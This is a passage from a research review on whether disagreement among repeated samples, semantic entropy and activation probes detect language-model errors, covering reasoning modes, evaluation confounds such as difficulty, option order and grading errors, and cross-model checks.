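Wrong reference answers could account for some of the rise. If a reference is wrong and reasoning leads the model to the true answer every time, the software counts eight identical correct answers as errors. Matching the questions doesn't fix this. Wrong references matter most on MATH-500, where each matched comparison uses about 20 questions.

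On the three mathematics sets, reasoning also cut the number of distinct answers to 43–65% of the original count. This is weaker evidence of concentration, because a model that makes fewer errors produces fewer distinct answers anyway. The multiple-choice results avoid this problem. Both modes used all the available options, but the wrong answers were more concentrated on particular options with reasoning on.

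### Voting and agreement with reasoning on

Concentrated errors should make majority voting less useful, but reasoning also leaves fewer questions on which voting matters. When most samples are right, the vote is almost always right too. With reasoning, the average share of questions where most samples are wrong fell from 37% to 14%. Althoubi treats these as the questions where the variety of wrong answers can determine whether the vote is right. This overcounts them, because some have no right sample, so voting can't produce the right answer.

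On questions where most samples were wrong but at least one was right, the vote gave the right answer 10% of the time in the reasoning settings and 14% in the others. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance.

On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of using one raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points with reasoning and 3.5 without. But the reasoning settings had much less room to improve, and both groups gained about a quarter of the improvement available to them. The raw figures therefore don't show that voting works less well with reasoning.

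Althoubi also tried giving some votes more weight, using signals such as token probability, answer length and the number of hedging words. Across 280 combinations of method, question set and model setting, no weighted vote was significantly better than a plain one after correction for the number of tests. Even before correction, only five had a p-value below 0.05, compared with 14 expected by chance. The weighted vote gave the same result as the plain vote 98.5% of the time and was right in 56% of the remaining cases.

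Agreement still ranked right and wrong answers well in both modes, but slightly better with reasoning off:

| Model and questions | AUROC, reasoning off | AUROC, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, MATH-500 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 8B, other four sets pooled | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 32B, MATH-500 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 32B, other four sets pooled | 0.89 | 0.83 |

These drops in AUROC need not come from concentrated errors. With reasoning on, single answers to MATH-500 are about 95% accurate, and at that level AUROC can fall even if agreement is perfectly calibrated. Pooling very different exams can also raise the AUROC with reasoning off, because the models were then usually wrong on AIME and their answers there probably varied a lot. On GPQA alone, the AUROC was about 0.74 for the 8B model and 0.77 for the 32B model, with reasoning on or off.

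That tie may hide a small loss when the model reasons. Lucky guesses limit the AUROC on multiple-choice exams, because the model's answers agree no more on a lucky guess than on a wrong one. Althoubi estimates that the limit for the 8B model on GPQA was 0.84 with reasoning off and 0.90 with it on, so agreement fell further short of its limit with reasoning on.

*When Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports a far larger drop on questions about images, with the AUROC of answer entropy falling from 0.90 for Qwen3-VL 8B Instruct to 0.49 for the Thinking version. These are separately trained models, so reasoning alone may not explain the gap. Entropy can also be computed in different ways. In Althoubi's results, entropy over the eight sampled answers was a reliable guide to errors, but entropy over the tokens of an answer was erratic.

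Reasoning doesn't always reduce variation, either. *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (2025) tested models on medical image questions, asking each question three times at temperature 0.8. Turning on thinking lowered the consistency of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 8.8% and that of ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL by 0.8%.

### How many samples does a reasoning model need?

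Each sample from a reasoning model can run to thousands of tokens, so a check that needs ten samples takes a lot of compute. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) measured what each additional sample contributes. It tested gpt-oss 20B, Qwen3 30B and an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 17 tasks. Most of the tasks were multiple-choice exams that mix recall and reasoning, but the mathematics group also included GSM8K and AIME.

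They drew ten samples per question and repeatedly picked two, five or eight of them at random. They also asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage, and averaged this over the samples that gave the majority answer. The combined score is the average of agreement and stated confidence. These are the AUROCs, averaged over models and tasks:

| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Science and technology | Humanities and other subjects |
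|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Agreement | 5 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

With two samples, agreement has only two possible values, because the answers either match or differ. The AUROC is then

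0.5 + ½ × (chance of a match when the majority answer is right − chance of a match when it is wrong)

An AUROC of 0.63 means that matches were only 26 percentage points more common when the answer was right than when it was wrong. Drawing more samples separates questions that would otherwise tie, and agreement was still getting better at predicting correctness at eight samples.

In every subject group, a score combining agreement between two samples with stated confidence did better on average than agreement among eight samples. Agreement and stated confidence therefore each contain information that the other lacks. For example, when two samples match, stated confidence can still rank that question against others whose samples match.

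Del and colleagues conclude that agreement doesn't overtake stated confidence with up to eight samples. This holds on average, but at eight samples agreement was ahead on four tasks, with the largest gaps on AIME (0.90 versus 0.82) and law (0.67 versus 0.59).

They also ran gpt-oss 20B with short and long reasoning, using the same total token budget for each. In mathematics, physics and psychology, agreement between samples predicted correctness much less well with long reasoning. This may be partly because the same budget allows fewer samples when each is longer. Long reasoning may also resolve uncertainty within a sample that would otherwise appear as differences between samples.

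### Plain factual recall

Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were often overconfident on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, which test factual recall. Much less is known about how reasoning affects repeated errors on such questions.

Reasoning can help a model recall facts even when there is nothing to work out. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with and without reasoning, drawing eight answers per question at temperature 1. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the text that originally preceded it, even if the model failed to answer ordinary questions about it. Among models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly accessible, compared with 5–20% of the facts that weren't stored.

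Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to reason, a larger share of the answers to each question was correct. This contradicts one possible explanation, that reasoning makes answers more varied, so that at least one of the eight is more likely to be right. For questions the model can answer, reasoning should therefore lower variance and raise accuracy together, which strengthens the link.

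Reasoning can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) found cases of this when Qwen3 models answered TriviaQA questions with and without reasoning. The paper suggests that when a model is unsure of a fact, a long chain of reasoning adds no evidence and may lead it to confuse one name with another. Resampling can expose these errors if they vary between samples, but not if the reasoning keeps leading to the same plausible name.

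Neither study measured how often wrong answers coincide. Comparing Qwen3's collision index on TriviaQA with and without reasoning would show whether reasoning concentrates recall errors as it does math errors.

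## How much of the measured link comes from the way it is tested?

Althoubi repeated his comparison on matched questions because turning on reasoning changed which questions the models got wrong. Few tests of variance and error include such a check. Their results also depend on the difficulty of the questions, the order of the options, the number of acceptable answers and how answers are marked, and any of these can create or hide a link.

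### Hard questions raise both variance and error

A test that mixes easy and hard questions can show a strong link even if variance reflects only difficulty. Suppose half the questions are easy, with an agreement of 0.9 and a 90% chance that the majority answer is right. The other half are hard, with an agreement of 0.5 and a 30% chance. Agreement is constant within each half, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones there, and the AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the halves raises the AUROC to 0.81.

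This isn't a problem for someone who only wants to know which answers to check, because errors are more common on hard questions. But the 0.81 result would disappear on a test where all the questions were about equally hard.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tried to separate the two effects using agents, which are models that take a series of actions, such as searches, before answering. Four models each answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times at temperature 0.7, for 8,000 runs in total. Answering these questions depends on finding and combining facts from supplied passages, so they test retrieval and reasoning more than factual recall.

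Mehta called a result consistent if the ten runs used at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they used four or more. Two runs can search differently and still give the same answer, so this measure differs from output variance. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the consistent results were. A question counted as easy if the four models' average accuracy on it was at least 80%, and as hard if that average was below 40%.

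| Model | All questions | Easy (132) | Medium (32) | Hard (36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3 | 16.5 | 34.3 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 32.8 | 6.8 | 15.0 | 8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.1 | −0.5 | 6.4 | −5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.6 | 11.2 | 6.7 | −5.6 |

Grouping questions by difficulty shrinks nearly all the gaps, and three of the four turn negative on hard questions. Marking errors caused part of that reversal. The software marked 52 of the 61 consistent results on hard questions as wrong, but a single annotator judged about 30% of those marks to be false. For example, the software rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the reference was "Pasek & Paul". Without the false marks, about 36 of the 61 results were wrong, or 60% instead of 85%. When Mehta marked answers by the share of words they had in common with the reference, consistent results on hard questions were 9 to 16 points more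 accurate than inconsistent ones for all four models. Some groups had as few as nine questions, so the exact size of these gaps is unreliable. The error rate on hard questions is also high partly by definition, because questions counted as hard if the models usually failed them.

With difficulty held constant, the correlation between the number of action sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. A link remained for three models but was weak for GPT-5 and Llama. The true correlations could be stronger, because the difficulty score includes the tested model's own accuracy, so holding it constant removes some of the link being measured. They could also be weaker, because an average over four models is a rough measure of difficulty, and holding it constant probably doesn't remove all of difficulty's influence.

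Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, avoided the first of these problems by scoring difficulty without the tested model. They took 500 questions from each of two sets of competition mathematics, which test reasoning, and scored each question by how many other models got it wrong. The correlation between a model's semantic entropy and this difficulty score averaged 0.51 on both sets. When they kept only the questions the tested model had solved, the correlation was still 0.40 on one set and 0.48 on the other.

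A model's output varies more on problems that are hard for other models, even when its own answer is right. Using variance to detect errors could therefore flag correct answers. But this doesn't prove that variance reflects general difficulty rather than the model's own knowledge, because a model can sometimes solve a problem that it usually gets wrong.

Difficulty doesn't seem to explain the whole link in mathematics. In *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?*, Yeom, Park and colleagues (2026) drew 40 solutions per problem from four models of 3B to 14B parameters, using problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. The number of different answers rose with the level and was higher for problems the models got wrong than for those they got right. But five levels are coarse, and the problems the models got wrong may be the harder ones at each level.

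The remedy is to report AUROC separately for questions of similar difficulty, using a difficulty score that leaves out the tested model.

### Agreement on a letter

On a multiple-choice exam, a model can give the same answer repeatedly because it tends to pick a certain position in the list. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions, which mix recall and reasoning, with each of the four letters correct 12 times. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 each answered every question 50 times with the options in their original order and 50 times in each of two shuffled orders.

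After shuffling, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 0.50 to 0.29 for mini and from 0.46 to 0.39 for GPT-4.1. Chance may account for part of mini's drop. Its 95% intervals overlap (0.35 to 0.65 before shuffling and 0.19 to 0.41 after), and a simple preference for some letters should have lowered accuracy about as much before shuffling as after, since the correct answers were evenly spread over the letters to begin with.

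The answers themselves are better evidence. Mini's majority answer had the same content in every option order on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's on only 56%. A few of these changes would probably have happened without reordering, because the vote was close. Both models also chose D only about 15% or 16% of the time, whichever option was there, compared with 25% for an even spread.

Some of the agreement on GPQA therefore reflects the position of the options, though these figures don't show exactly how much. Avoiding D can't be the main reason, since Zhang and colleagues found that a single general preference among letters explained little of the agreement on wrong answers. Position may matter most when the model has already narrowed the choice to two or three options.

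If a model picks C whenever it doesn't know the answer to a four-option question, its guesses look certain when the options stay in the same order, because every sample agrees. Researchers can avoid this by shuffling the options separately for each sample and comparing the content of the chosen options, not their letters. The model's guesses then spread over all four options and show up as high variance. This requires no extra samples.

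### Several right answers and unclear questions

Agreement can be low without any error if a question has more than one right answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured how much this matters by writing 539 factual recall questions in three versions. The first has one right answer. The second accepts any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out a detail, so that nobody could answer it without asking what was meant. GPT-5 drafted the questions and people checked them all. These are the AUROCs of semantic entropy:

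| Model | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.782 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.804 | 0.738 | 0.734 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.767 | 0.761 | 0.715 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.648 | 0.745 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.731 | 0.620 | 0.715 |

Whether a question had several right answers made little difference to the link between variance and errors in Llama 8B or Qwen, but a great deal in Llama 70B and GPT-4.1. *Why Don't You Know?* suggests that a smaller model may know only one of the acceptable answers and repeat it, while a larger model knows several and alternates between them. The larger model's right answers then vary as much as many of its wrong ones.

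Semantic entropy ranked errors slightly better for Llama 70B than for Llama 8B on questions with one right answer, but far worse on questions with several. The larger model made only 62 errors on the first set and 83 on the second, so each of its AUROCs has a standard error of about 0.03. Its small lead on the first set could easily be chance, but its AUROC deficit of 0.165 on the second almost certainly isn't. Someone who used only the second set would conclude that the signal gets much weaker as models grow.

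Unclear questions cause the opposite problem. The models asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time. They usually settled on one reading and gave consistent answers, so variance was low. *Why Don't You Know?* counted any such answer as wrong, even if it was true under the model's reading, so not all of these answers are factual errors in the usual sense.

An earlier study, *MAQA* (2024), also found that AUROC fell more on questions with several right answers than on ambiguous ones. It compared its own multi-answer questions with AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, most of which still call for a single answer. Filtering out both kinds of question, or reporting them separately, would keep them from distorting the main result.

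### Random marking errors

Even when a question is clear, the software or the person marking it can make mistakes. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show that the effect depends on whether the mistakes are related to the uncertainty score. If they aren't, they pull the AUROC toward 0.5. The formula simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

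where a is the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b is the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong.

Suppose a model is right half the time and 10% of its answers, chosen at random, are graded incorrectly. A true AUROC of 0.80 would then come out as 0.74. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, calculate that a perfect AUROC of 1.0 would come out as 0.90 under the same conditions.

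The same marking error rate lowers the measured AUROC more when the model is more accurate. If the model is right 90% of the time, 9% of all answers are wrong and marked wrong, and another 9% are right but marked wrong. b is then only 0.5, and a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.65. Two models with equally informative variance would therefore score 0.74 and 0.65 only because one makes fewer errors. Wrong reference answers distort the result even more, because they can make a repeated right answer look like a self-consistent error.

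Amit and colleagues removed the need for judgment in marking by using tasks with answers a program can compute, such as multiplying matrices or predicting the output of code. They tested more than 50 models on long answers and marked each item separately. None of the tasks tests factual recall, and the scores came from token probabilities and stated confidence, not repeated samples. Even with reliable marking, the signal was often weak. Many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7 when items were compared only within the same response. Pooling items from all responses can give a higher figure, because it also reflects how well a score separates easy tasks from hard ones.

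Exact marking can also overcount errors. The software compared items by their position in the list, so one missing item could cause every later item to be marked wrong.

Unreadable answers can distort the variance itself. In an example from Bao and colleagues, Qwen3 8B answered seven rewordings of a mathematics problem. It chose A three times and E twice, and the software couldn't extract an answer from the other two replies. The researchers counted those two as matching nothing, so 4 of the 21 pairs of replies agreed, a consistency of 0.19. Leaving them out would have given 4 of 10 pairs, or 0.40. Both rules are reasonable, but smaller models may produce more unreadable replies, so the choice of rule could affect a comparison between sizes.

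### Answer length

Errors in marking answers right or wrong can raise the AUROC as well as lower it if they are related to the uncertainty score. Santilli and colleagues prove this in general and use answer length as their main example. Marking by word overlap (Rouge-L) tends to reject long answers. If the reference is "Paris", the reply "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 and fails at the usual threshold of 0.3, while "It is Paris" scores 0.5 and passes. The total probability of an answer also falls as it gets longer, because each extra token multiplies it by a number below 1. A score based on that probability therefore rates long answers as uncertain, and because Rouge-L tends to mark the same answers wrong, the score appears to detect errors better than it does.

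One study compared seven ways of marking answers from four models of about 7B parameters on four question sets, three of which test factual recall. The ranking of the uncertainty scores changed with the marking method. Answer length alone did well as an uncertainty score when answers were marked by word overlap, but came last when another language model marked them. Four people also judged each of 450 answers, and their verdicts agreed most closely with the language models' marks.

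*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives figures for two models on three sets of factual recall questions, marked first by word overlap and then by GPT-4o-mini:

| Model and score | Word overlap | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, semantic entropy (average) | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy (average) | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Mistral 7B, perplexity (NQ-Open only) | 0.852 | 0.584 |

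For Mistral, scoring answers by word overlap inflated semantic entropy's result, and it inflated perplexity's much more, from poor to excellent. For Llama, the choice of scoring method hardly affected semantic entropy's result. Showing Mistral five example answers, which encourages replies in the reference format, cut the gap between methods for semantic entropy from 0.07 to 0.02.

Length bias therefore doesn't explain away the link between variance and error, but it could explain some differences between studies. It may also be mistaken for an effect of model size, since models differ in how long their answers are. Length bias should affect the discrete version of semantic entropy less, because that version counts answers without using their probabilities.

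Santilli and colleagues recommend using a language model to mark answers and checking its marks against human marks on each new task. They also warn against using the same model to mark the answers and compute the uncertainty score, because its mistakes could then affect both.

### A fairer comparison of sizes

Two models of different sizes fail on different questions, so their AUROCs are calculated from different sets of errors. Suppose a small model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and a large one gets 100 wrong, all of which the small model also misses. On the 100 shared errors, each model has an AUROC of 0.65. On the other 300, which are easier, the small model has an AUROC of 0.85. Its overall AUROC is therefore 0.80, against 0.65 for the large model. Output variance seems to track errors less well in the larger model, although it does equally well in both models on the errors they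 share.

One way to correct for this is to compare the models on the same pairs of questions, using only pairs where both models got the first question wrong and the second right. Each model's score is the share of pairs in which the wrongly answered question has the higher variance, counting ties as half. This method leaves out errors that only the small model makes. Those errors matter to anyone using that model, so the ordinary AUROC should be reported as well.

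The rest of the design follows from the faults above:

- Test at least four sizes from one family and release, with the same post-training.
- Give every model the same clearly worded questions, each with one right answer. Keep factual recall separate from reasoning, and recheck the reference whenever several models unanimously contradict it.
- Fix the prompt, the temperature and the number of samples, then confirm that the temperature setting works. Mehta found that Gemini 3 Pro repeated the same actions in more than 99% of runs at temperature 0.7 until a second sampling setting was changed.
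- Shuffle multiple-choice options for every sample.
- Have a model from another family mark the answers, and have people check some of its marks at each size. One overall error rate isn't enough, because the same rate distorts the results more for an accurate model.
- Report accuracy, the self-consistent share of errors, the AUROC for each kind of error, and how often unanimous answers are wrong.

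The test also needs many questions. A model that is right 95% of the time makes 100 errors in 2,000 questions, and an AUROC of 0.80 based on 100 errors has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.03. A difference of 0.05 between two model sizes could therefore be due to chance.

Tan and colleagues' experiment on five sizes of Qwen2.5 already uses much of this design. The main things to add are the number of unanimous right answers and an AUROC for each kind of error at every size.

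## Does a model hold signs of its errors that its variance does not show?

When a model gives the same false answer in every sample, its output variance can't be used to detect the error. But the model's activations might be. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token and passes to the next layer, and they might differ between true and false answers even when the samples don't vary.

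Researchers look for such differences with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations from answers already marked right or wrong. The simplest kind computes

chance that the answer is right = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations (3,584 numbers for Qwen2 7B), w holds a weight for each number, b is a constant, and σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the predictions fit the marks. Once trained, a probe needs only one pass through the model instead of ten samples. But it needs marked answers for training and access to the activations, which companies rarely give for commercial models.

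Some evidence suggests that activations contain information that samples don't. *Inside-Out* (2025) found cases in which a model could rank the right answer above every wrong candidate but never produced it in 1,000 attempts. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) looks for hidden facts without using activations. It supplies the first token of the right answer, checks whether the model can complete it, and compares the result with those for equally likely wrong beginnings. In some self-consistent errors, the model may hold the right answer without producing it, but neither paper shows how often this happens.

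### Probes on common misconceptions

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes on 11 models of up to 14B parameters. Their main test was TruthfulQA, the set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions. They also computed semantic entropy from five samples at temperature 0.7. It averaged 0.06 for right answers and 0.12 for wrong ones, so both kinds varied little. Its AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. A breakdown by model gives slightly higher figures for the probes:

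| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (0.1B) | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium (0.4B) | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.58 | 0.94 |

However, semantic entropy measures variation in a model's own answers, while the probes classify true and false answers that TruthfulQA supplies for each question. The model would probably never have given many of those false answers, so they should be easier to recognize than its own mistakes.

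In one small test on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the AUROC for Qwen2 7B was 0.96 on supplied answers but only 0.69 on answers the model had chosen itself. Cho and colleagues also had the model write its own answers to 300 TruthfulQA questions, but their two automatic marking methods gave conflicting results too often to produce a usable AUROC.

The probes may also have learned features of TruthfulQA rather than a general sign of truth. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other question sets. Training on several sets raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models, so some of the signal carries over.

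Another experiment suggests that the signal affects what the model writes. Cho and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations of Qwen2 7B while it answered TruthfulQA questions. The error rate was 61% when they pushed the activations toward "wrong" and 52% when they pushed them toward "right". Adding random directions made almost no difference.

Probes don't always do much better than the model's outputs. On three ordinary question sets, asking Qwen2 7B whether a supplied answer was true (AUROC 0.93 to 0.95) worked about as well as reading its activations (0.91 to 0.97). Cho and colleagues didn't test semantic entropy on those sets, so their comparison of probes with variance covers only misconceptions.

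### Recognizing a name and knowing the facts

Some internal signals show whether a model was trained on text about a subject, which is different from whether its answer is right. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, separated the two using Bielik, a family of Polish models. Brzezinka asked each model one-sentence factual recall questions about 42 famous athletes, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones.

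Brzezinka measured how widely activity was spread across a layer just before the model started its answer. If aᵢ is the activation of unit i, its share of the activity is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

The sum of the squared shares is 1 when one unit has all the activity and close to 0 when it is spread over many units. A second version uses the entropy of the shares. Neither version requires training or repeated samples. The table shows the better of the two for each model, next to semantic entropy from five samples at temperature 0.7.

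| Bielik model | Spread: famous vs invented (AUROC) | Semantic entropy: famous vs invented (AUROC) | Famous athletes described correctly in all five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0.78 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 0.76 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 0.71 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 33 of 42 |

The spread of activations detected invented names better than semantic entropy did at every model size. It also separated famous athletes from obscure real ones, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00, so its success isn't just due to invented names looking odd.

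The 1.5B Bielik model already separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, although it could rarely describe the famous athletes without a mistake. Accuracy rose steeply with size, but the familiarity signal had almost no room to improve. The signal started lower in Google's Gemma 4, where its average AUROC across athletes, cities, writers and musicians rose from 0.83 in the smaller of two models to 0.91 in the larger. The familiarity signal may therefore improve with size too, but the test was too easy to show this in Bielik.

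Detecting wrong answers was much harder. Among the famous athletes, the spread of activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.68 to 0.75 in the three larger models. Even that separation may be due to chance, because the figures come from the best layer and the better measure for each model. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels of 84 names, the best result averaged about 0.65, and chance should produce higher values with only 42 names.

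Semantic entropy did better at detecting errors, with AUROCs of 0.78, 0.83 and 0.87 in the same three models. But these figures cover all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones, whom the models were almost certain to get wrong. They also use a stricter marking rule, under which the 11B model described 19 athletes correctly. At least 84 of its 107 errors were therefore probably on unfamiliar names, so much of its 0.87 may again reflect familiarity. The 4.5B model described only two athletes correctly under this rule, so the apparent improvement with size means little. A fair comparison would test semantic entropy on the famous athletes alone.

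Larger Bielik models answered more consistently about famous athletes. Average semantic entropy fell from 0.91 in the 1.5B model to 0.26 in the 11B model, where the maximum for five samples is 1.61. Brzezinka notes that these consistent answers could still contain invented details, such as a championship the athlete never won.

A model may also have an internal sign of unfamiliarity and not act on it. The Bielik models refused only twice across 2,520 answers. Gemma 4 12B, given the same prompts, refused in all five samples for 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 7 of the famous ones.

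*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for errors about familiar subjects. In one of its examples, a model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often appear together in its training text. The same association would produce a right answer to a question about where he studied. A model that names Portland as the birthplace of someone it knows nothing about is making a different kind of error, because that answer doesn't depend on any such association.

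Researchers sorted a model's errors into two groups by blocking information about the subject from reaching the point where the model produces its answer. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for right answers, they classed the error as associated with the subject. In Llama 3 8B, 1,406 of 8,787 errors met this test. Existing detection methods had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors and 0.86 to 0.93 on the rest.

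Associated errors were much more common for well-known subjects. They made up about 29% of Llama's errors on the third of subjects most viewed on Wikipedia, but about 1% on the least viewed third. Users who mostly ask about well-known people and places may therefore encounter more of the errors that internal signals miss. Cheang and colleagues defined these errors by their internal cause, so some of the wrong answers may still vary between samples.

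### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Training a model to predict its own accuracy might work better than using the spread of its activations, which was never trained to detect errors. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models this way in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*. They found that, outside the subjects used in training, the predictions mostly followed the consistency of the model's answers.

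They used multiple-choice questions on medicine and academic subjects, which the models answered directly without written reasoning, and arithmetic problems. They didn't draw repeated samples. Accuracy was the probability the model gave to the right option, and consistency was

1 − (entropy of the option probabilities) / ln(number of options)

Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. A model that gives the same wrong option 99% of the time therefore has high consistency and almost no accuracy. A probe, trained together with small adjustments to the model, predicted accuracy before the model answered, and was always tested on topics it had not been trained on.

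Training raised the average correlation between predicted and actual accuracy to 0.73, from 0.04 when the researchers simply asked the untrained models for a percentage. But on medical and academic questions, the predictions correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. For Qwen3.5 9B on medical topics, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. That model's predictions were far too high on many questions where it consistently chose a wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing.

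On arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test problems. The training included harder multiplication and easy addition, and the test used multiplication by a single digit. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy on medical or academic questions, their predictions again tracked consistency.

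One argument is that a probe for consistency transfers across subjects because a model can compute its consistency on any question, while accuracy has to be learned subject by subject. A falsehood learned from training text can produce the same internal signal as a fact. If so, the probe could make repeated sampling unnecessary but would miss many of the errors that sampling misses.

Tan and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't a fixed limit. Their probes read the activations after the model had answered, and some were trained on sets in which every wrong answer was a self-consistent error. Consistency couldn't do much to separate right answers from wrong ones in those sets, since nearly all the right answers were consistent too. Probes trained on science questions and tested on trivia, or the reverse, still had an average AUROC of 0.75 on self-consistent errors, compared with close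 to 0.5 for semantic entropy.

This is the most direct evidence that a model's activations can show signs of an error that its samples don't, because the probes were applied to mistakes the model itself made repeatedly. They may have succeeded where Yax and colleagues' probes did not because they had access to the answer, or because consistency did not predict correctness in their training data. An experiment that changed one of these conditions at a time could show which matters.

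### Checking with a second model

If models repeat different errors, a second model may recognize a mistake that the first one doesn't. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors made by Qwen2.5 14B. They therefore showed each question and answer to a second model, trained another probe on its activations, and combined the two predictions:

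combined score = (1 − λ) × (first model's probe) + λ × (second model's probe)

They chose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, on a separate set of answers. The second model was Qwen2.5 14B, except when that model had given the answers, in which case it was Llama 3.1 70B. These are the AUROCs for self-consistent errors when training and testing used the same question set, both of which mainly test factual recall:

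| Answering model | SciQ: own probe | SciQ: both probes | TriviaQA: own probe | TriviaQA: both probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The second model improved detection in every case, by 0.06 on average. When training and testing used different question sets, the average gain was 0.08, from 0.75 to 0.83. Self-consistent errors were still harder to detect than inconsistent ones in every case.

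Much of the gain may come from using a larger second model rather than a different one. For Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, Tan and colleagues tried four second models:

| Second model | Second model's probe alone | Both probes | Weight on the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

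The first model's probe had an AUROC of 0.83 on its own. When Qwen2.5 72B was the second model, the best weight on that probe was zero, so the prediction used only the larger model. Choosing a second model from another developer raised AUROC by only about 0.01 at either size. Someone who can run a 70B model could also ask it the question directly, and the experiment doesn't show whether using it to check a small model's answer works better than doing that.

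The method also needs answers marked right or wrong and a second model whose activations can be read. Users of commercial chatbots can compare only the models' answers, and a disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong.

The benefit of comparing two models' answers depends on how many errors the models share. Suppose a model gives unanimous answers to 740 questions, of which 700 are right and 40 are wrong, an error rate of 5.4%. A second model disagrees with 105 of the right answers and repeats 4 of the wrong ones. Keeping only the answers on which both models agree cuts the error rate to 0.7% but also discards 105 right answers. If the second model repeats 20 of the wrong answers instead, the error rate falls only to 3.3%.

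The 9.6% figure probably overstates how well comparing answers would work for two equally good models. Llama 3.1 70B is five times the size of Qwen2.5 14B and probably answered many of those questions correctly. The figure also counts only errors that Llama repeated in every sample. The overlap can be much higher on questions that both models get wrong. On GPQA, the GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong option in about two-thirds of such cases, roughly twice the rate expected by chance.
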